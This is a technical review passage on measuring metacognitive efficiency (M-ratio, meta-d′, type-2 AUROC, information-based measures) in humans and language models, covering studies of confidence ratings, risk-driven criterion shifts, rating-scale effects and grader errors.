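Until recently, psychologists mostly took the properties of these measures for granted. Rahnev tested 17 of them on six datasets of people doing two-choice perceptual tasks. Five were raw measures: meta-d′, the type-2 area, two correlations between confidence and correctness, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. Rahnev corrected each of these for task performance, once by division and once by subtraction, which gave ten more. The ratio for the type-2 area, for example, is the observed area divided by the area an ideal observer would get. The last two come from explicit models of how noise gets into the ratings.

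To check validity, Rahnev altered a few confidence ratings, lowering them by a point on some correct answers and raising them by a point on some wrong ones. A valid measure should fall as a result, and all 17 measures tested did. In one dataset, changing 2% of the ratings lowered average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and changing 6% lowered it to 0.72. Precision, the size of such a drop relative to the measure's ordinary fluctuations, was similar for all but one measure.

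Rahnev then tested all 17 measures in the two ways described earlier for the type-2 area, by making the task easier and by recoding the ratings to raise average confidence. The first test used three datasets, with 20, 466 and 484 participants. The table gives both effects in standard deviations and the agreement between scores from different days, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence | Agreement between days, 400 trials |
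|---|---|---|---|
| Type-2 area | +2.29 | +0.51 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 | 0.71 |
| Type-2 area, ratio | −0.39 | +0.09 | 0.36 |
| M-diff | −0.58 | +0.43 | 0.47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 | 0.42 |

Division removes most of the effect of task performance but slightly overcorrects, and subtraction overcorrects more. The two model-based measures did about as well as M-ratio here, with effects of 0.29 and 0.06. The raw measures agree more between days, but this may only be because they depend on task performance, which is fairly stable from day to day.

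Rahnev also tested the effect of response bias, using a dataset in which rewards and prior odds pushed people toward one answer. None of the 17 measures changed significantly, but with ten participants and two confidence levels, this result does little more than rule out very large effects.

Rahnev concludes that M-ratio remains a good default. It has flaws, but no other measure clearly beats it on the same tests, and several do worse on at least one. He expects model-based measures to replace it eventually, and advises using one as a check whenever task performance or confidence bias could explain a result.

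This defense covers a limited range, which matters for language models. Rahnev excluded people with accuracy below 60% or above 95%, and people who gave the same rating on more than 85% of trials. These criteria would exclude many language models. If a model rates nearly everything 95 or higher, most cells of the table are almost empty, and its M-ratio depends on a few unusual ratings. Among models that use the scale, the bias result suggests that a more confident model may get a slightly higher M-ratio just because it is more confident, so a comparison should also report average confidence.

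### How many answers the ratio needs

M-ratio is noisy, but estimates of how noisy are inconsistent. Rahnev correlated scores from odd and even trials and found an average of 0.42 across the measures with 50 trials, but 0.86 with 100. A measure that reaches 0.42 with 50 trials should reach only about 0.6 with 100, by the standard formula for how reliability grows with test length. Agreement between scores from different days was much lower, at 0.23 for M-ratio with 100 trials. People do change between days, but probably not enough to explain so low a value.

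*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) gives more reason for caution. It analysed data from 6,912 participants in the Confidence Database, a public collection that then held 145 datasets. When each half of a person's trials had fewer than 400 trials, the correlation between the M-ratios from the two halves was at most about 0.6. At that length, a person's score in one half was on average no closer to their own score in the other half than to the average of everyone. The correlation rose to about 0.7 with 400–600 trials per half and 0.85 with 600–800. Rahnev attributes the low correlations to datasets that mix conditions. That may be part of the reason, but Guggenmos's numbers fit better with the sampling error in the worked example, where even 1,000 answers left a standard error of 0.10.

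Accuracy matters as much as the number of trials. In Guggenmos's simulations, subjects who were right 60% of the time needed about 1,000 trials for a correlation of 0.6, while subjects who were right 80% of the time reached 0.8 with 400–600. M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, so when $d'$ is small, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. This can produce extreme values. Even among people with at least 400 trials and a $d'$ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. With fewer than 200 trials, these shares were 4% and 10%. Rahnev recommends tasks with a $d'$ above 1, or about 69% accuracy.

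Language models are easier to test than people in that they don't tire, so a researcher can give them thousands of questions. Repeating the same questions doesn't help much, because the result still depends on which questions are in the test. If a weak model performs near chance, its M-ratio may be too uncertain to compare with a stronger model's, even if the experiment measures the stronger model well.

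### Does the ratio still depend on accuracy?

Guggenmos's main finding is that no current measure is independent of task performance. To test this, the study split each person's trials into two halves, calculated $d'$ from one half and efficiency from the other, and fitted a line relating the two across people. M-ratio has $d'$ in its denominator, so if both came from the same trials, a chance overestimate of $d'$ would lower the ratio and create a spurious negative relationship.

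| Measure | Change for each extra unit of $d'$ |
|---|---|
| M-diff | −0.17 ± 0.02 |
| M-ratio | −0.08 ± 0.03 |
| M-ratio, limited to 0–1.6 | −0.07 ± 0.04 |
| Logarithm of M-ratio | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| M-ratio, hierarchical estimate | −0.19 ± 0.05 |

The hierarchical estimate performs worst among the ratios, which is another reason to use it carefully when accuracies differ. The logarithm looks best, but it still correlated weakly and negatively with $d'$ when Guggenmos pooled all participants.

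M-ratio falls only modestly as $d'$ rises. If the same slope applied to language models, one with a $d'$ of 3 (93% accuracy) would score about 0.16 lower than an equally efficient one with a $d'$ of 1 (69%). That matters when the median person in the database scored about 0.8, but it is far less than the distortion in the raw measures. If the more accurate of two models has an M-ratio lower by 0.1 or so, the dependence on $d'$ alone could explain the difference. It can't explain a higher M-ratio in the more accurate model, and in that case it has probably hidden part of the difference.

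This reasoning fails when performance is near chance. Guggenmos simulated observers with a fixed amount of noise in their confidence reports. Their M-ratio fell toward zero as $d'$ approached zero, peaked at a $d'$ of around 2, and then declined slowly. In the human data, the rise at low $d'$ was much less clear, partly because few people performed that badly. A weak model could therefore have a low M-ratio simply because its task is too hard.

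Part of the dependence may be real. Guggenmos points out that people who are good at a task might also be better at judging their answers, or that effort spent on the task might leave less for the rating. A correlation between M-ratio and $d'$ therefore cannot by itself show that the measure is faulty. Rahnev's comparison avoids some of this problem by making the task easier for the same people, and it also finds a small negative effect on M-ratio.

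### When confidence arises in a different way

The most serious objection concerns the ideal-observer model. In *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, Rausch and colleagues (2026) simulated observers that form their confidence in six different ways. M-ratio was unaffected by $d'$, the decision criterion and the confidence criteria under only one of them. Under each of the other five, it depended on these quantities in at least some settings. Researchers had often treated M-ratio as though it controlled for performance and criteria however the ratings were produced.

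The one exception is a process in which the observer, after answering, discards the evidence it used, draws a new value from a bell curve cut off at the criterion, and rates its confidence from that value. The likelihood formula describes this process if one reads it as an account of what the subject does. The fraction in the formula is the probability that a new draw falls between two confidence criteria, given that it lies on the side of the chosen answer. It would be surprising if people or language models worked this way.

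Rausch and colleagues also ran simulations with settings fitted to real data. The correlations between M-ratio and the quantities it should control for ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the process simulated. They conclude that a difference in M-ratio between two conditions need not reflect a difference in metacognitive efficiency.

Rahnev's defense partly answers this. Whatever process people use in perceptual tasks, making the task easier changed their M-ratio by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the large correlations in some of the simulations don't seem to arise for those subjects and tasks. But this empirical result about people does not carry over to language models. A model might compute its stated confidence from the evidence behind its answer, from the wording of the question, or from patterns it learned in training. If two models compute it differently,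 the same M-ratio could describe quite different abilities, and the slope from the human data would not apply to either.

A researcher can check for this directly by varying the difficulty of the task for each model, for example by deleting more or fewer words from the sentences, and calculating $d'$ and meta-d′ separately at each level, which avoids the inflation that comes from mixing levels. If M-ratio stays flat as $d'$ changes, comparing the two models by a single ratio is reasonable. If it doesn't, the researcher can still compare them at levels where their $d'$ is the same, which may mean giving the stronger model harder sentences. The researcher should set the levels in advance, because choosing sentences by whether a model got them right would distort both numbers. If one model has the higher meta-d′ at low $d'$ and the other at high $d'$, neither is more efficient overall, and an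 average would hide that.

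## Two-choice experiments on language models

Servajean and Servajean applied meta-d′ to three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three two-choice tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the", which the experimenters had deleted from about half the sentences. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each sentence went into a new conversation. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the sentiment task and 10,000 of each of the others.

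They fitted each model and task separately with Fleming's Bayesian code, so no group average influenced the results. The fit estimates $d'$ and meta-$d'$ together, and the intervals below allow for error in both.

| Task | Model | $d'$ | M-ratio (95% interval) | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) | 0.80 |
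| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) | 0.55 |

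All nine M-ratios are below the ideal value of 1, but none is very low. A model's M-ratio on one task doesn't reliably predict its M-ratio on another. Mistral had the highest value of all on sentiment and one of the lowest on missing words, while GPT-5 stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across tasks. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, whereas DeepSeek ran with its thinking mode off, which may partly explain the difference between their M-ratios.

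### Opposite rankings

Across the nine conditions, type-2 AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with $d'$. The M-ratio's correlation with $d'$, calculated from the figures in the table, was 0.45, which is hard to distinguish from zero with nine conditions. For example, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.87 on sentiment and 0.73 on speech or writing, but its M-ratio was almost the same on both.

Servajean and Servajean highlight one pair of conditions that AUROC and M-ratio rank in opposite order. DeepSeek on sentiment has the higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.67), and Mistral on speech or writing has the higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.69). The main reason is the difference in $d'$. An ideal observer with a central criterion and a continuous rating scale would have an AUROC of about 0.92 with DeepSeek's $d'$ of 3.24, and about 0.83 with Mistral's 2.30. DeepSeek's ratings reflected a smaller share of its evidence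 than Mistral's did, but DeepSeek had so much more evidence that its ratings still separated right from wrong answers better.

Tied ratings widen the AUROC gap between DeepSeek and Mistral. On a continuous scale, the meta-d′ values would correspond to AUROCs of 0.83 for DeepSeek and 0.77 for Mistral. The observed AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.67, so Mistral fell much further below its expected value. Mistral had many ties because, outside the sentiment task, it used essentially only two of the five ratings.

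This pair is weaker evidence about efficiency than it looks, because the M-ratios differ by 0.08, and the human data in the previous section suggest that M-ratio falls by about that much for each extra unit of $d'$. A clearer case in the same table is GPT-5 on speech or writing, which has an M-ratio 0.17 higher than DeepSeek on sentiment but an AUROC 0.08 lower. The dependence on $d'$ could explain less than half of the 0.17 difference.

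Equally efficient ratings can differ greatly in usefulness. DeepSeek's ratings on sentiment and Mistral's on missing words both have an M-ratio of 0.69, but their AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.55, respectively.

### Stated risk and the decision criterion

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean did not ask for confidence ratings. They repeated the tasks with prompts that described one of the two answers as high-risk if wrong, and measured the criterion $c$. A higher $c$ means the model needs more evidence to give the second answer. Each cell lists three values of $c$, for prompts that described the first answer as risky, mentioned no risk, and described the second answer as risky.

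| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.63, 0.25, 0.93 | 0.14, 0.21, 0.31 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.70 |
| Speech or writing | −1.21, −0.13, 1.00 | −0.43, 0.05, 0.23 | −0.27, 0.17, 0.15 |
| Missing word | −1.43, −0.03, 0.77 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.83 | 0.12, 0.21, 0.57 |

In 25 of the 27 pairwise comparisons, $c$ moved significantly toward caution about the risky answer. GPT-5's shift was large on every task, but some others were tiny, such as DeepSeek's on sentiment.

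To become more cautious without losing accuracy unnecessarily, a model has to change its answers where the evidence is weak and keep them where it is strong. GPT-5 did this on sentiment, where its criterion moved from −0.63 to 0.93 with no clear change in $d'$. At a $d'$ of 3.24, that shift lowers the rate of correct second answers from 99% to 75% and the rate of wrong ones from 16% to 0.5%. If GPT-5 had switched the same share of its second answers at random, the rate of wrong ones would have fallen only to 12%, and $d'$ would have dropped to about 1.9. The answers therefore draw on graded evidence, including evidence that the model never states.

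This is a modest form of using uncertainty, because subtracting a constant from the score of whichever answer the prompt calls dangerous would produce the same pattern without any estimate of the chance of being right. Abstention is a harder test, because the model has to recognize when the evidence for either answer is weak. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that models allowed to abstain on two-choice visual tasks withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally, and nearly all the answers they gave were correct.

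Their study also supports the use of signal detection theory. They treated the difference between the scores of the two answer tokens as the evidence and varied how easy the images were. The theory predicts that as images get easier, this difference grows for correct answers and shrinks for wrong ones, because an error on an easy image should only just cross the criterion. Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern on all three visual tasks. The full pattern did not hold in complex visual reasoning, so the theory may not suit harder tasks.

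The criterion also helps explain why, on sentiment in the first experiment, Mistral and DeepSeek were wrong more than half the time when they gave the lowest rating. They gave it on 1.9% and 0.8% of trials, respectively. Mistral's criterion $c$ was 0.39 when the prompt mentioned no risk. With $c$ at that value, the model gives the first answer when the evidence is between 0 and 0.39, even though such evidence slightly favors the second. Most of these answers are wrong, and they get low ratings because the evidence is close to the criterion.

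### Whether the shift has the right size

If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, the criterion that minimizes expected cost is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

where $C_2$ is the cost of wrongly giving the second answer and $C_1$ the cost of wrongly giving the first. GPT-5's criteria on sentiment would be ideal if the risky error were about 8 times as costly as the other in one direction and 20 times in the other. Servajean and Servajean tested only one level of risk for each answer, so their results give the direction of the shift but can't show whether it was too large or too small.

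Models do worse in experiments that state numbers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them how common each kind was. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, shifted their answers too little given the stated rates, and most of the post-trained versions shifted too much. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models fail even at simple two-way decisions with unequal penalties for errors unless they receive extra training. A model can fail there by changing its belief when penalties are mentioned or by applying the penalties wrongly to a sound belief, and a shift in $c$ doesn't show which happened.

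A preference for one answer word also shifts the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which tested when models choose to act, reversed some of its questions so that "no" meant acting. Most models looked cautious under the normal wording, but for 4 of the 16 models tested with reversed questions, a preference for one word explained nearly all of the apparent caution. A fixed preference can't explain why $c$ moved in opposite directions in the risk experiment, but it can distort the baseline value of $c$.

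*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) has a good test of whether models use the size of a stated cost. It raises the cost of missing a high-risk patient from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, then does the reverse. A model passes only if its risk ratings for most patients move toward "high" in the first case and toward "low" in the second.

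### Rating scales and round numbers

Dai and Wang varied the scale on which models stated their confidence. Multiples of five made up 89–97% of ratings on the usual 0–100 scale and 71–83% on a scale from 0 to 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58–68% of ratings, though they are only 7 of the 36 permitted values. On that scale, 9–21% of ratings were also well outside the permitted range. When the prompt defined 60 as "no confidence at all" and 100 as certainty, ratings clustered near the top, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered just 3% of the range.

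Dai and Wang recommend a 0–20 confidence scale. The M-ratio averaged 0.82 across seven models on that scale, compared with 0.76 on 0–100 and 0.70 on 0–5. But their questions included math problems with open-ended answers, for which Cacioli considers the ratio undefined. They also calculated both $d'$ and meta-d′ from how often confidence exceeded a threshold on right and wrong answers. Their ratio therefore compares two measures derived from confidence, so their 0.92 for GPT-5.2 is not comparable with the 0.86 for GPT-5 in the table above.

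The thresholds, at 90% and 95% of the scale, also affect the comparison between scales. On a 0–10 scale, only the top rating exceeds either threshold. On a 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, exceeds the lower threshold but not the higher one. This could account for some of the 0–20 scale's apparent advantage. The finding that ratings pile up on round numbers is well supported, since it only requires counting, but the best scale for a two-choice test is still an open question.

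### One prompt or two

Servajean and Servajean asked for the answer and the rating in the same reply, and note that two successive prompts might give different results. Other researchers ask for the rating in a separate call. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the second prompt repeats the question and includes the model's answer, and the model picks one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses much the same method, and for reasoning models the second prompt can also include the original reasoning.

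The second call gives the model a chance to reconsider after answering, which can raise the M-ratio. Leaving out the original reasoning could lower it, because the model would then give its rating without evidence it used to answer. Either format is reasonable, but results from the two should not be compared with each other.

### When the task is too easy

Meta-d′ depends on the ratings of wrong answers, and a very accurate model gives few wrong answers. At a $d'$ of 3.24, accuracy is about 95%, so 20,000 trials yield roughly 1,000 errors. Servajean and Servajean chose 20,000 trials after simulating an observer with a $d'$ of 3.2. At a $d'$ of 5, 20,000 trials would yield only about 120 errors.

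In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked gpt-4.1-nano to choose between Alzheimer-type and depression-related impairment in invented cases. In 108 scored answers, the model made seven errors, all of them Alzheimer-type cases that it attributed to depression. With no errors in the other direction, $d'$ is infinite unless the researcher adds a small constant to the counts. Nazzal treats the resulting M-ratio of about 0.31 as exploratory, and it is nearly useless as an estimate of efficiency. The AUROC of 0.88 also depends on the same seven errors.

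### Choosing between models at run time

Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, used meta-d′ to decide which of two image classifiers to trust on each picture. Their system received each classifier's current confidence and its meta-d′ over the previous 100 pictures, updated every 50. It picked a classifier, then adjusted its policy based on whether the answer was right. After 1,000 pictures, the system was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better classifier in each of four pairs. With vision-language models, which were already 94–99% accurate, the gain after 4,000 pictures was 0.1 points for one pair and 1.0 for the other.

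The task doesn't suit the measure. One of the image sets has ten categories, so it provides no two-choice decision from which to calculate $d'$. A window of 100 pictures is also far too short, because a model that is 98.7% accurate makes about one error in 100 pictures, and its meta-$d'$ then depends almost entirely on its confidence in that one answer.

The gains also don't show that meta-d′ was useful, because Trinh and colleagues compared their system with single classifiers but not with the same system given only the confidence scores. With a few thousand graded answers, one could use a simpler method: record how often each model is right at each confidence level, then follow the model with the better record at its current level. A sound test of meta-d′ would check whether a system using it beats this method on a two-choice task.

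### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, no model released that year appears to have an M-ratio from a sound two-choice test. Laubrock ran a two-choice pilot with confidence ratings on four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but used the ratings to test how well they separated human from AI messages and reports no meta-d′. The models labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Nazzal tested GPT-5.5 but could not estimate even type-2 AUROC because the model performed at ceiling.

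The largest set of recent results comes from *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which collected stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 four-choice questions each. Type-2 AUROC was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.79 for Opus 4.7 and 0.65 for GPT-5.4. These figures are not corrected for accuracy, and Opus 4.6 got 95% of the questions right, which leaves only about 75 errors.

Cacioli's partial workaround for comparing an older model with its successor is to look only at questions that the older one got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly and was almost as confident as its predecessor on the rest, so most of the gain came from making fewer errors. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80 between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the errors,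 but it was 8 points less confident than Opus 4.1 on the rest. That looks like better self-monitoring, although some drop is expected on questions where the older model was unusually confident.

### A recipe for a two-choice test

1. Pick a task with two possible answers, equal numbers of each, and adjustable difficulty. Aim for an accuracy of roughly 70–93% for every model, which corresponds to a $d'$ between 1 and 3.
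2. Use about 10,000 different items per model and put each in a new conversation. In the study by Servajean and Servajean, that many trials gave intervals of ±0.05 to ±0.12 around the M-ratio. This is enough to detect a difference of 0.1 only if the models spread out their ratings.
3. Vary the order and wording of the two answers, so that a preference for one word doesn't pass for a decision criterion.
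4. Try out the rating scale on separate items. If one rating takes up more than 85% of the answers, change the scale before the main test.
5. Use the same prompt format and the same rules about reasoning for every model.
6. Leave out ratings that the software can't read, and report how many there were. In the first version of Cacioli's atlas, the software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. The model's AUROC was 0.53 with those values and 0.80 without them.
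7. At each level of difficulty, report $d'$, $c$, meta-d′ and the M-ratio with intervals, along with type-2 AUROC, average confidence and the number of errors.
8. To test the use of uncertainty without a report, state the costs as numbers, make each answer the risky one in turn, and use at least two cost ratios. Then compare the shift in $c$ with the ideal one and check that $d'$ stays the same.

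## Open-ended questions and information-based measures

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. A model asked who wrote a novel, for example, could give any of thousands of names. The type-2 ROC curve still works for these questions because it only requires a grade and a confidence for each answer. The M-ratio can't be used because it divides meta-d′ by the $d'$ of a two-way decision, which the model doesn't make here.

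### One table used twice

Software will still produce an M-ratio if a researcher relabels the data to match the format that the usual fit requires. The researcher treats correct answers as one kind of stimulus and wrong answers as the other, then sorts the confidence scores into, say, eight bins. The top four bins count as the response "correct", with ratings from 1 to 4, and the bottom four as the response "wrong".

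But in this table $d'$ compares the share of correct answers in the top four bins with the share of wrong answers there. It therefore measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well the model does the task. Meta-$d'$ measures that same separation from the same table.

Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart. Then $d'$ and meta-$d'$ are both 1, and their ratio is 1. If the curves are two standard deviations apart, both values are 2 and the ratio is still 1, although the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.92. Only sampling error, or scores that don't follow bell curves of equal width, can make the ratio differ from 1, and neither has much to do with self-monitoring.

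The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported M-ratios of this kind for four models on trivia questions. Cacioli withdrew them in the second version, explaining that the method forces the ratio to be near 1 by construction. The M-ratios had ranked the models in almost the same order as the slopes of their z-ROC lines (rank correlation 0.95), so they mostly reflected unequal spread in the confidence scores. A more suitable measure reversed the comparison between models.

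### Metacognitive information

The replacement comes from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a share $p$ of a model's answers is correct, the uncertainty about whether any one answer is correct is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, as with a coin toss, and 0 when the model is always right or always wrong. Knowing the model's confidence usually reduces the uncertainty. Dayan calls the average reduction meta-$\mathcal{I}$, and it is the mutual information between confidence and correctness:

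$$\text{meta-}\mathcal{I}=h\big(P(\text{correct})\big)-\sum_c P(c)\,h\big(P(\text{correct}\mid c)\big)$$

where $c$ runs over the confidence levels. Dividing by the first term gives the fraction of the uncertainty that confidence removes. Cacioli uses this fraction, called metacognitive information below.

The earlier example of 60 correct and 40 wrong answers shows the calculation.

| | High | Medium | Low |
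|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 44 | 34 | 22 |
| Share correct | 82% | 53% | 27% |
| Remaining uncertainty, bits | 0.684 | 0.998 | 0.845 |

The uncertainty is $h(0.6)=0.971$ bits before the confidence is known, and on average $0.44\times0.684+0.34\times0.998+0.22\times0.845=0.826$ bits afterwards. Knowing the confidence therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.145 bits, or about 15%.

Ratings with an AUROC of 0.74 can score this low because entropy falls slowly as the chance of being right moves away from 50%. Learning that an answer has an 82% chance of being right instead of 60% still leaves 0.684 bits of uncertainty. People's scores can be just as low. Dayan gives the example of a person who judged the tilt of a faint pattern 998 times and was right 855 times. The person was right on 415 of the 420 high-confidence judgments and 440 of the 578 low-confidence ones. The ratings removed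 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a judgment was right, or 16%.

The measure ignores the labels on the confidence levels. If the model in the table swapped "high" and "low", its AUROC would drop from 0.74 to 0.26, but its metacognitive information would stay at 15%. This is reasonable if users can learn what each label means from graded answers, but it's a drawback if they take the labels literally, so the AUROC should be reported as well.

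Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the measure suits open questions. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, points out that Dayan built it for two-choice tasks, and proposes a generalization that tracks every stimulus and every response. The generalization would not work for trivia, because almost every question has its own answer and no combination of stimulus and response occurs often enough to estimate its probability. But the simpler formula needs only a right-or-wrong grade and does not require two choices, so Cacioli's position is sound.

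### Bins and small samples

Token probabilities and probe scores are continuous, so the researcher has to sort them into bins before applying the formula, and the choice of bins affects the result. In the worked table, merging the medium and low ratings lowers the score from 15% to 12%, and merging high and medium lowers it to 9%. Merging cannot raise the score, and it leaves the score unchanged only when the merged levels have the same share of correct answers.

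Dayan counts this sensitivity as an advantage, because a rater who can reliably tell an 82% chance from an 88% chance knows more than one who can't. In data from 20 people who rated their confidence on a nearly continuous scale, the information rose on average as the number of bins grew from two to ten, though it was leveling off. The position of the bin boundaries also matters. In two simulations, spacing four bins evenly changed meta-$\mathcal{I}$ from 0.10 to 0.12 bits in one and from 0.62 to 0.60 in the other. Researchers can't directly compare scores from studies that use different bins.

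More bins also make a second problem worse. Even if confidence has nothing to do with correctness, the share of correct answers will differ a little from bin to bin by chance, and the formula counts those differences as information. With $B$ bins and $N$ answers, the expected excess is roughly

$$\frac{B-1}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

That is 0.014 bits for three ratings and 100 answers, about a tenth of the 0.145 bits in the example. With eight bins it would be 0.05 bits.

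The usual remedy is a permutation correction. The researcher shuffles the confidence scores among the answers, which destroys any real link to correctness, and recalculates the information. Cacioli repeats this 2,000 times and subtracts the average from the original score. In the example, this lowers the score to about 13%. The shuffled results also show how large a score chance alone can produce. If the researcher chose the bin boundaries to maximize the score, as Dayan did, the correction has to repeat that search for each shuffle, or the boundaries should come from separate answers.

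### What the division by entropy corrects

Dividing by entropy serves a different purpose from dividing meta-d′ by $d'$, although the two look analogous. The table shows the results of dividing by entropy for three ideal observers that rate their confidence on a continuous scale in a two-choice task.

| | $d'=1$ | $d'=1.68$ | $d'=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 80% | 93% |
| Entropy of correctness, bits | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
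| Meta-$\mathcal{I}$, bits | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Meta-$\mathcal{I}$ divided by entropy | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three observers are fully efficient by M-ratio, but metacognitive information rises more than fivefold across them. Nearly all of the rise between the second and third observers comes from the division. The measure therefore describes sensitivity, though Cacioli often calls it efficiency.

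Dayan offers a second version that does parallel the M-ratio. It divides meta-$\mathcal{I}$ by the value an ideal observer with the subject's own $d'$ would reach, so all three observers would score 1. The entropy version is for raters who know much more than went into the answer. One simulated rater, which received good evidence of its own after a weak decision, had 12 times the information of the ideal observer. That number is hard to interpret, whereas the entropy version gives 0.7, meaning that the ratings removed 70% of the uncertainty. Only the entropy version is available for free answers, because the other needs a $d'$. Cacioli acknowledges that open questions therefore rule out the correction needed to compare models.

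The difficulty goes beyond the missing $d'$. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) show that in a two-choice task, the information that an answer and its confidence together give about the truth can vary widely at the same accuracy. At 70% accuracy, it is 0.12 bits if every answer is equally reliable, 0.18 bits if the evidence is normally distributed, and 0.40 bits if the subject is certain on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. The answer alone provides 0.12 bits in each case, so confidence adds 0, 0.06 and 0.28 bits. People answering general-knowledge questions may be closer to the third case than to the second, since they often either know a fact or don't.

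Meyen and colleagues propose a score that runs from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the upper bound for the subject's accuracy. This removes one kind of dependence on performance, but it doesn't reproduce the M-ratio either. The three ideal observers in the table would get about 0.19, 0.32 and 0.52. That is a flaw if one regards the bell curves as a limit the observer can't help, but not if one regards them as part of what the score should measure. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen are testing the information measures with the same tests on human data that Rahnev used for the other 17 measures.

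Open questions make the entropy ceiling more reasonable. In a two-choice task a guess is right half the time, so even a subject who knows when it is guessing can't remove all the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. A guess at the name of a river is almost always wrong, so a model that could tell its guesses from its knowledge would score close to 1. A low score on open questions therefore means there is room for improvement, though it doesn't show whether the missing information exists anywhere in the model.

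### A link that came from the grader

Cacioli's study used four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, and Llama 3 8B with and without instruction training. Each model answered 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers in all. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and sorted it into eight bins of equal size. The main results come from TriviaQA at a temperature of 1. These figures are from the second version of the paper.

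| Model | Accuracy | Metacognitive information | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43% | 0.328 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 43% | 0.292 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54% | 0.276 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60% | 0.143 | 0.747 |

The less accurate a model was, the more its confidence revealed about whether its answers were correct. On Natural Questions, Mistral again scored highest on metacognitive information and Gemma lowest, but the two Llama models swapped places. Cacioli cautioned that four models would show a perfect ordering, in one direction or the other, by chance one time in twelve, and that the second set of questions doesn't add more models. He also suggested a mundane explanation, which is that a weak model makes many blatant errors with low confidence, while a strong model's remaining errors are near misses that look much like correct answers.

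The pattern was false, although the explanation for it is plausible. In the third version, Cacioli reported that the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The grader compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and allowed for small differences in spelling. It marked a correct answer wrong if the list lacked that form of the name, or if the model put the name in a long sentence. Models phrase their answers differently, so the grader lowered some models' measured accuracy far more than others', which created the apparent link between accuracy and efficiency.

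With the corrected grades, metacognitive information ranges from 0.151 to 0.300. The highest value is still about twice the lowest, but the results no longer support the idea that better models have less informative confidence. Type-2 AUROC ranks the four models in the same order, so the new measure adds little on this sample. One reason is that entropy hardly changes when accuracy is near one half. It is at least 0.97 bits for any accuracy between 40% and 60%, so dividing by it does not change the ranking.

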